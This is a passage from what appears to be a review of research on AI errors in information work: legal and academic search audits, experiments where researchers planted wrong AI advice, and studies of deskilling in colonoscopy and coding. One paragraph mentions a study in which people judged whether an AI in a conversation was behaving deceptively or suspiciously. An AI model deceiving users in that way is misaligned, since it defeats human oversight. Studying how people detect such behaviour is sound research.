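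The publishers' claims depended on a narrower definition of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true as long as every link leads to a real case. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. A lawyer who confirmed only that the case existed would have missed the error. They would have had to open the opinion and check the judge's name, and errors about what a case decided take even longer to catch.

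These rates describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and the researchers said their results did not apply to it. UNC Law Library's post *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still gives 17%–33% in the present tense as the rate for legal research systems. It cites the paper's 2025 journal version, so many readers would take the figure for a recent measurement. ScottAI made the same kind of mistake when it relied on an old news item about audiobooks.

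The finding about design is less dated. A tool can search a carefully edited legal database, retrieve real cases and still misread them, so lawyers have reason to test any newer product for this error.

### Academic search

Researchers also need to know whether an academic search tool will return the same papers when they repeat a question. In *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about AI search, informally tested older versions of three tools that work with established databases. Each tool uses an LLM to turn a plain question into a Boolean query, which is keywords joined by AND and OR. When Tay repeated a question, Web of Science Research Assistant and Primo Research Assistant each wrote a different query about one time in five, and Scopus AI did so about one time in two.

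The queries vary because the LLM may choose different synonyms each time, but Web of Science Research Assistant displays the query it used. Tay found that running this query in the ordinary database produced the same top eight results in the same order, so a searcher can save the query and repeat the search exactly.

Scopus AI's searches are harder to repeat and record because it also runs a vector search. A vector search turns the question and each document into a list of numbers and looks for the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. To save time, many such systems return documents that are only approximately the closest, and these can vary between runs. The searcher also has no readable query to save.

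In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* (August 2025), Tay concluded from several studies that the papers cited by the best "deep research" tools support about 80% of the claims attributed to them. At that rate, a report with 50 cited claims would contain about ten that the cited papers do not support.

The best academic tools, however, almost never invented references, and Tay describes a simple way to prevent it. The database gives each retrieved passage an identification number, and the LLM cites that number instead of the reference. Ordinary software then replaces the number with the stored reference and flags any number that has no match. This guarantees that the paper exists, but the LLM can still attach its number to a claim that isn't in the paper.

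Tay thinks such tools are still useful if people use them to get an overview of an unfamiliar field and then read the papers. A few misattributed claims do little harm to someone who is about to open the sources, but much more to someone who pastes the report into a literature review.

*Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* (Featherstone, 2026) reports on tests at Canada's Drug Agency, which prepares reviews of medical evidence. In autumn 2023, the agency's information specialists listed 51 search tools and built a method for scoring them. A year later, they compared the three that ranked highest and found that performance was inconsistent and varied across tasks. The specialists now use AI search only for particular tasks or types of project. An overall error rate would have been less useful to them, because a tool that is good at finding a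 few key papers may be unsuitable for a review that has to find every relevant one.

### Why low recall leaves no sign

An auditor can check every claim in an answer by reading its sources. To measure recall, the auditor also needs a list of the documents the tool should have found, which exists only if someone has already searched thoroughly, for example for a published systematic review.

Suppose an answer cites ten papers, all of them real, relevant and correctly described. Its recall is 100% if those are the only relevant papers and 20% if there are fifty, but the answer reads the same either way. The omission can reverse the conclusion, for instance if the ten papers report that a treatment works and most of the other forty report that it doesn't.

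Older Boolean search systems can report how many documents match a query, because each document either matches or does not. A searcher who adds a term and sees the count drop from 3,000 to 40 may suspect that the term is too narrow. Tay notes in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that vector search has no such count. It ranks documents by how close they are to the question, with no natural cut-off, and the tool shows the top few. The old count was only a hint, as Blair and Maron's lawyers discovered, but it could prompt a searcher to try again.

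Publishers can keep their content out of the index that Primo Research Assistant searches, and some library tools have content filters that block certain topics. Some gaps in results therefore have causes other than ranking.

Differences between repeated searches can reveal that a tool is missing papers. If two runs of the same question each return ten relevant papers and have six in common, at least 14 relevant papers exist, so each run found at most 71% of them. Identical results don't prove high recall, because the tool may miss the same papers every time.

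Tay reports that AI search tools which search repeatedly, follow citations and use an LLM to judge relevance find more of the relevant papers than a single vector search does, but he still considers exhaustive searching a weak point. In 2026 he presented a study of how consistently two of these tools, Undermind and Consensus, return the same papers. He described the results as "interestingly wrong" but has not yet given figures.

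### Whether a user would have noticed

Auditors look for errors, often with the right answer in front of them, but users rarely do. As in the example of the three imaginary tools, the number of errors that get through depends partly on how many of them users catch, and audits don't measure that.

Whether an error is noticed depends on the user as well as the tool. In an audit by Forum AI, a Gemini answer put the increase in some Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. An insurance analyst would probably have questioned those figures, but a student might not have. Hardly anyone would notice a share price that was wrong by a few dollars, another kind of error found in the same audit.

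Users can also get better answers than the ones auditors score by following up. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first reply and usually gets a better answer. An audit that scores only first replies overstates how many errors remain for someone who does this.

Some people may check answers less than they used to. Xu and colleagues measured what AI Overviews contain, not how readers use them, but they cite a randomised field experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Fewer readers then reach the pages where they could discover a mistake. However, many people who used to click may not have read closely enough to find one. Measuring how many errors people catch would require an experiment that gives them answers with known errors.

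## Whether people notice AI errors: controlled experiments

Researchers usually measure how many AI errors people catch by planting the errors. They give participants a set of questions and an AI adviser, secretly make some of its answers wrong, and compare scores on those questions with scores where the advice was right. The better designs also include people working without AI, because people get questions wrong on their own too. If 40% of unaided people miss a question and 60% miss it after bad advice, the advice accounts for only 20 percentage points of the failures.

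Planting errors also reduces the number of answers an experiment needs. To observe how people handle 500 errors, a researcher would need 25,000 answers from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, but only 1,000 from one that is wrong half the time. The drawback is that participants then use a tool that makes far more errors than the ones most people use at work.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

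Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with a total of 1,372 people. They preregistered the experiments, putting their predictions and planned analyses on record beforehand. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

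Participants could consult GPT-4o, a since-superseded OpenAI model, in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use the AI chat. They got 71.0% right when the AI was right, about 25 points more than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, nearly half of them. When participants did open it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

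The 80% figure is too high as a measure of harm because the planted answer was the one people tend to give anyway, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point drop accounts for this, but it is smaller than the effect on people who used the chat regularly. In the second experiment, participants without a time limit got 47% right on a puzzle they had to solve unaided, but those who opened the chat at least twice got only 20% right when the AI was wrong.

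Even so, the chat helped on average. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, but participants who used it still scored about 51%, against 46% for people working alone. If right advice adds 25.2 points and wrong advice takes away 14.3, people would do better without the AI only if it were wrong more than 64% of the time (25.2 / (25.2 + 14.3)).

That threshold is so high because people find these puzzles hard, so correct advice helps them a lot. An expert has less to gain. Suppose a cataloguer is right 95% of the time when working alone, 97% with correct advice and 80% with wrong advice. The AI would lower her overall accuracy if it were wrong more than about 12% of the time.

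Some participants also relied too little on the AI. When it could have given them the right answer, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they didn't ask.

### Confidence, time pressure and rewards

Having the chat made people more confident. Their average confidence rating was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and those who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The answers people felt surer of were right somewhat more often, but a librarian who checks only the AI answers that feel doubtful would probably miss many of the errors.

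The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they got 33% right, compared with 47% for people with no time limit. With the same 30-second limit, people who used the chat at least twice got 71% right when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. People with a time limit and correct advice therefore did much better than people with no limit and no advice, which helps explain why people under time pressure turn to AI.

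In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

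Wrong advice still hurt the participants who received rewards and feedback. Their accuracy fell 19 points, from 64% unaided to 46% when the AI was wrong. The control group's accuracy fell 12 points, from 42% to 31% (both drops were calculated before rounding). Each participant answered only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between the two drops is uncertain, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the drop smaller.

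Participants got the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Employers could easily reward accuracy, but immediate feedback is rare in information work. A librarian who passes on a wrong answer, for example, may never learn that it was wrong.

### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, where the person hands over one piece of the work and stays in charge of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave also distinguish it from automation bias, which they take to cover specific errors, and describe surrender as a broader tendency to stop thinking a question through.

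Shaw and Nave's three experiments give solid evidence of how often people accepted wrong AI advice, but much weaker evidence of how often they stopped thinking, which was not measured directly. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. They rejected its answer and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, which counted as offloading. Surrender would therefore include someone who worked through the puzzle, fell into the usual trap and then saw the AI agree. Neither count includes people who accepted a right answer without thinking.

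The researchers accept that deferring to the AI can be sensible when it is more accurate than the person. Fok and Weld made a similar point when they proposed judging a person's strategy instead of the outcome.

These puzzles only partly resemble professional work. They are easier to check than most work, since it takes seconds to see that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10. People who skip that check may well skip one that takes five minutes. But participants had no catalogue to consult and no professional reputation at stake, and the planted answer was the one their intuition suggested. A librarian can look up a reference, and has no intuition that a false one is right. Shaw and Nave also caution that they tested one kind of reasoning, in a single session, under controlled conditions.

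### Doctors and flawed diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested professionals on a task closer to their own work. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, other medical resources or neither.

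Half the doctors received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of them. The trial's registry entry on MedPath describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them, so accepting one would count as over-reliance. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

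Three doctors scored each participant's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

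The advice contained errors in only three of the second group's six cases. If those averages cover all six, and the group did as well as the other doctors on the three cases with sound advice, its first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Some of the doctors who were right will have caught the error, and others will not have looked at the advice.

Since everyone had the training, the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it did not remove the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a nudge as a remedy.

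Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the lower scores need not reflect automation bias. The trial can't settle this because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT. Testing it would require a third group that received the same flawed recommendations under a senior colleague's name. If those doctors did equally badly, there would be no reason to attribute the lower scores to a special deference to machines.

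The objection is plausible, because experts also miss errors unrelated to AI advice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had inserted into a paper.

The choice of remedy depends on why people accept AI errors, even though the harm to a patient or library reader is the same whatever the cause. Teaching people about AI's weaknesses might reduce a bias towards machines, but it would do less for people who are poor at spotting wrong information. They would need better ways to check any source, including a colleague.

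### Reviewing court files with real AI errors

The experiment closest to document work used an AI tool's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant in a debt case does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff must first check that the file meets a list of legal requirements. The average file has about 55 pages, and staff spend about four minutes on it.

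The researchers built an assistant that finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and recommends whether to count each requirement as met. Every recommendation links to the supporting passage, highlighted in the original document. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 files, some with the assistant and some without. They had up to ten minutes per file.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
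|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students were 5.3 points more accurate on average with the assistant and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of its mistakes. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

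Students showed some over-reliance. Across the requirements, they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but the errors they avoided by following correct recommendations outweighed these mistakes.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When unaided students rejected a file because of the last payment date, they were right 41% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. The effect on missed defects is less clear, because few files had defects. Students with the assistant spotted 94% of the files with mismatched amounts, compared with 61% for unaided students. They spotted 63% of the files with an address problem, compared with 68%, a difference of one file out of 19.

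These students had more than twice as much time per file as court staff and, unlike them, a checklist of every requirement. They also used the tool for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance or under-reliance could develop over weeks or months.

Existing human review also misses errors. The court had granted every request for default judgment in a random sample of about 90, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to require denial. An AI tool can therefore improve on existing review even if people sometimes trust it too much.

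### Two suggested answers, or a question in parts

A person can correct an AI only on questions where the person knows more than the AI does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how common those questions are. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered questions about facts, long texts, advanced science and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The model got 69% right and a majority vote of the people got 50%, excluding one set of questions on which the model was nearly perfect.

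The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. The best rule for passing questions to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The participants were not experts, so specialists answering questions in their own field might have corrected many more of the model's errors.

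The researchers then tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about what the model scored alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

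Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the puzzle experiments, where wrong advice pushed people below their unaided score. Wrong advice did not do that here, perhaps because unaided accuracy was only 28% and had little room to fall, or because the second suggestion helped some of the people the first had misled. Offering a choice of two answers made people more accurate but did not measurably help them catch the model's errors.

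The other method split each question into about nine parts. The model answered the parts it was confident about, passed the rest to a person and combined the answers. The benefit of this method did not depend in the same way on whether the model had been right. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. The 122 questions were spread across eight sets, so a few answers could produce any of these changes.

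Splitting the question into subtasks did not help participants detect deception. When asked whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model would produce subtasks about gardening, so participants never had to consider whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. Similarly, a searcher handling a research enquiry could approve every step of an AI's plan without noticing that the plan had left out what the reader wanted to know.

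### When people catch errors

Before an error can be corrected, someone has to suspect it, check it and act on the result. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies with these steps in mind. They were interested in AI services that an organisation offers under its own name, such as an airline's chatbot or ScottAI in a library. All 18 looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at whether people checked it and two at whether they were sceptical. So when participants accept a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether the participants suspected nothing, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

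One of the 18 did record what people were doing. Liu and colleagues inserted false information into an LLM's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who accepted the most errors often copied whole paragraphs and started without reading the task properly, whereas those who accepted the fewest read it carefully first. Some people hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

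Making AI answers easier to check seems to help people catch errors more than warnings do. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Cited sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it seem complete.

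This could explain part of the difference between the puzzle and court-file results. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments gave explanations for its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it accepted those answers. The court assistant showed the passage it had relied on, and students caught most of its mistakes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways, including how often the AI was wrong and whether participants saw checking as their job.

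People can also fail to benefit from an AI that is usually right. The review describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Some used an LLM, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would. The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Most of this loss occurred in the interaction between people and models that could have given the right answer, so catching errors would not have closed the gap.

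Blanchard and colleagues found little research on services that organisations actually run. People may be less sceptical of a chatbot with a library's name, since they expect a library to have checked its information, but the evidence does not yet show whether they are.

### Planted error rates and real ones

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than most of the tools in recent audits. If it had been wrong 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 67% instead of 51%.

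Participants might have caught a smaller share of the errors, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that people check a reliable system less. But even if they had got every puzzle wrong when the AI was wrong, they would have scored 64%, compared with 46% for people working alone. On tasks that people find hard, a good tool can improve their results even if it makes them much less likely to catch an error.

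In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI tool's error rate. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

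People responded only weakly to the errors they saw. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid less because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and perhaps disliked risk. Those reasons explain less well why seeing five errors instead of one lowered the average bid by only 6 cents.

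Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the two effects, 23 cents and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. A researcher who sees an AI tool get a simple date wrong may therefore be no more wary of it than one who sees it fail at something difficult.

Participants saw a summary of how many errors the tool had made, so the experiment measured how known errors affect demand, not whether people notice them. The other experiments measured responses to wrong advice but did not compare different error rates. So none of them tests whether users let more errors through when a tool is more accurate, as in the earlier example of Tools A and B. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, but the AI was almost always wrong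 by design. The effect may be weaker or stronger when the AI is usually right.

Planted errors can also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review research papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that an LLM had written into the papers. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Human readers could use this poor fit as a clue, in which case experiments with inserted text would overstate how many real errors people catch. The puzzle experiments probably have the opposite bias, because people already found the planted answer tempting.

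The court-file experiment avoids both problems. The assistant was wrong on 2% to 13% of judgements, depending on the requirement, and nobody had designed its errors to be obvious or tempting. Of the experiments in this section, it is therefore the best guide to how people review documents with a tool that links to its evidence, though only for their first afternoon of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff still open the highlighted passages months later.

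## Whether AI use weakens skills: experiments and clinical records

The experiments with planted errors measured how people work while they have an AI tool. To learn whether using the tool changes what people can do alone, researchers have to take it away and test them again. They have done this with doctors, software engineers and people recruited online. In *Is AI ruining our skills*, a news report for *Nature*, Lenharo (2026) treats the results from both medicine and software as evidence of deskilling, but people often use that word for three separate effects without distinguishing them.

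People who use AI can lose a skill, fail to learn it because the AI does the work they would have learned from, or keep it but try less hard once the AI is gone. A searcher who has lost a skill needs practice and one who never learned it needs teaching, but one who is only trying less hard may need neither.

Each effect requires a different test. Researchers need a record of how well the same people used to work unaided to detect lost skill. Employers often have one, which is why *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the most visible kind of harm. Researchers have to compare learners who used AI with learners who did not to detect a skill that people never acquired. To detect reduced effort, they need a sign such as how often people skip a question they could have tried.

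### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible adenomas on the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compares 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

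They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

However, Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the diagnostic figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the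 doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

A change in the mix of patients seems a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may be less urgent cases, and more than a third of the records give no reason for the examination. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find.

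Some of the study's other figures also fit a change in patients at least as well as a loss of skill. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, almost exactly as often as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with skill loss. In patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.92, compared with 1.91 before. Less observant doctors would probably have missed some of these too, although the sample is too small to be sure.

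Most puzzlingly, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed before they had the tool. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, so the rate with AI should have been higher than the old one. The rates with and without AI could both be low because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less careful whether or not the tool was on. Being out of practice at unaided work would explain only the drop in examinations without AI.

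These objections weaken the result but do not refute it. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. Instead, it fell at all four centres. However, it fell most at the two that had started highest, and part of that drop may be a return to normal after an unusually good quarter.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill. Their study counted what doctors found, so it can detect worse performance but can't distinguish between these two causes. In their published reply to letters about the study, they say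 they designed it to generate hypotheses.

### Two studies that found no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed these 4,712 examinations.

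The researchers tracked the doctors' performance with a running total of how far each result was above or below what they expected, so a lasting change in performance would change the slope of the plotted total. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change.

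The Polish and Japanese studies both measured unaided work by doctors who were still using AI at other times. The Polish study compared two short periods, which left little time for doctors' skills to change for other reasons, but other events that winter could have affected the result. The Japanese study covered three years, so a single disruption matters less, but doctors also had time to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Neither study followed a group of doctors who never used AI.

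*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, calls the study's result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the tool. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, since the Polish study included only experienced ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors did before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

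The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. This final rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
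|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, including 7 less experienced |
| Period | 6 months | 3 years | About 3.5 years |
| AI use at the time of the unaided examinations | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |

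Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be real but temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once they stop using it. The experienced doctors in their trial did the final examinations an average of about four months after the AI-assisted ones, so a brief dip could have passed. The trial also does not rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for these doctors is compatible with a final rate anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%.

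The Japanese study drew criticism as well. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The researchers attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between patients, since most of these cancers were large enough for doctors to see without AI. That is plausible, but if the matching missed such differences, changes in the patients could also have affected the trend in unaided detection.

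Experienced doctors may therefore perform somewhat worse without AI while getting used to it, but nobody has yet shown that they lose the skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Engineers learning something new

A doctor with decades of practice has a skill to lose, but a new recruit may never gain it, as Bainbridge warned.

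Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI use weakens skills in a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers at the AI company Anthropic. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

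The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so one of those averages may be slightly off. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 engineers without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them what to look for. Finding faults is also the skill engineers most need to check AI-written code.

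Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
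| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that scores depend on whether people use the assistant to understand the work, but it can't prove it because people chose how to use the assistant. The more capable or curious engineers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. Some of the groups are also very small.

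The main result is better supported, because the researchers assigned people to AI or no AI at random. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding that they impair learning. But the experiment consisted of a single session with a quiz straight afterwards, and the researchers paid the engineers a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could. An engineer who expected to use Trio for the next year might have tried harder to understand it.

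Staff told not to use AI during a test may use it anyway, as participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. On the first recruitment platform, about a third of those told not to use AI used it. Stricter instructions reduced that only to about a quarter, so the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings.

Trials with students have given mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary school students. Those who practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later unaided exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes trials that found no loss or a gain. In one of them, students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam.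 Such gains are unsurprising, since AI can give explanations as well as answers.

### Effort after the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online, on whether using AI reduces effort. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more questions to do alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping a question as a sign of giving up.

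| Final three questions | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the control group lost more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before making the AI available and used that score to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be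 due to chance.

Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers in each experiment. The rest comes from questions people tried and got wrong. Those who had used AI may have tried less hard at these too, but the control group also had more practice because they had worked through every earlier question alone. The gap may therefore reflect both reduced effort and missed learning, which the experiments only partly separate.

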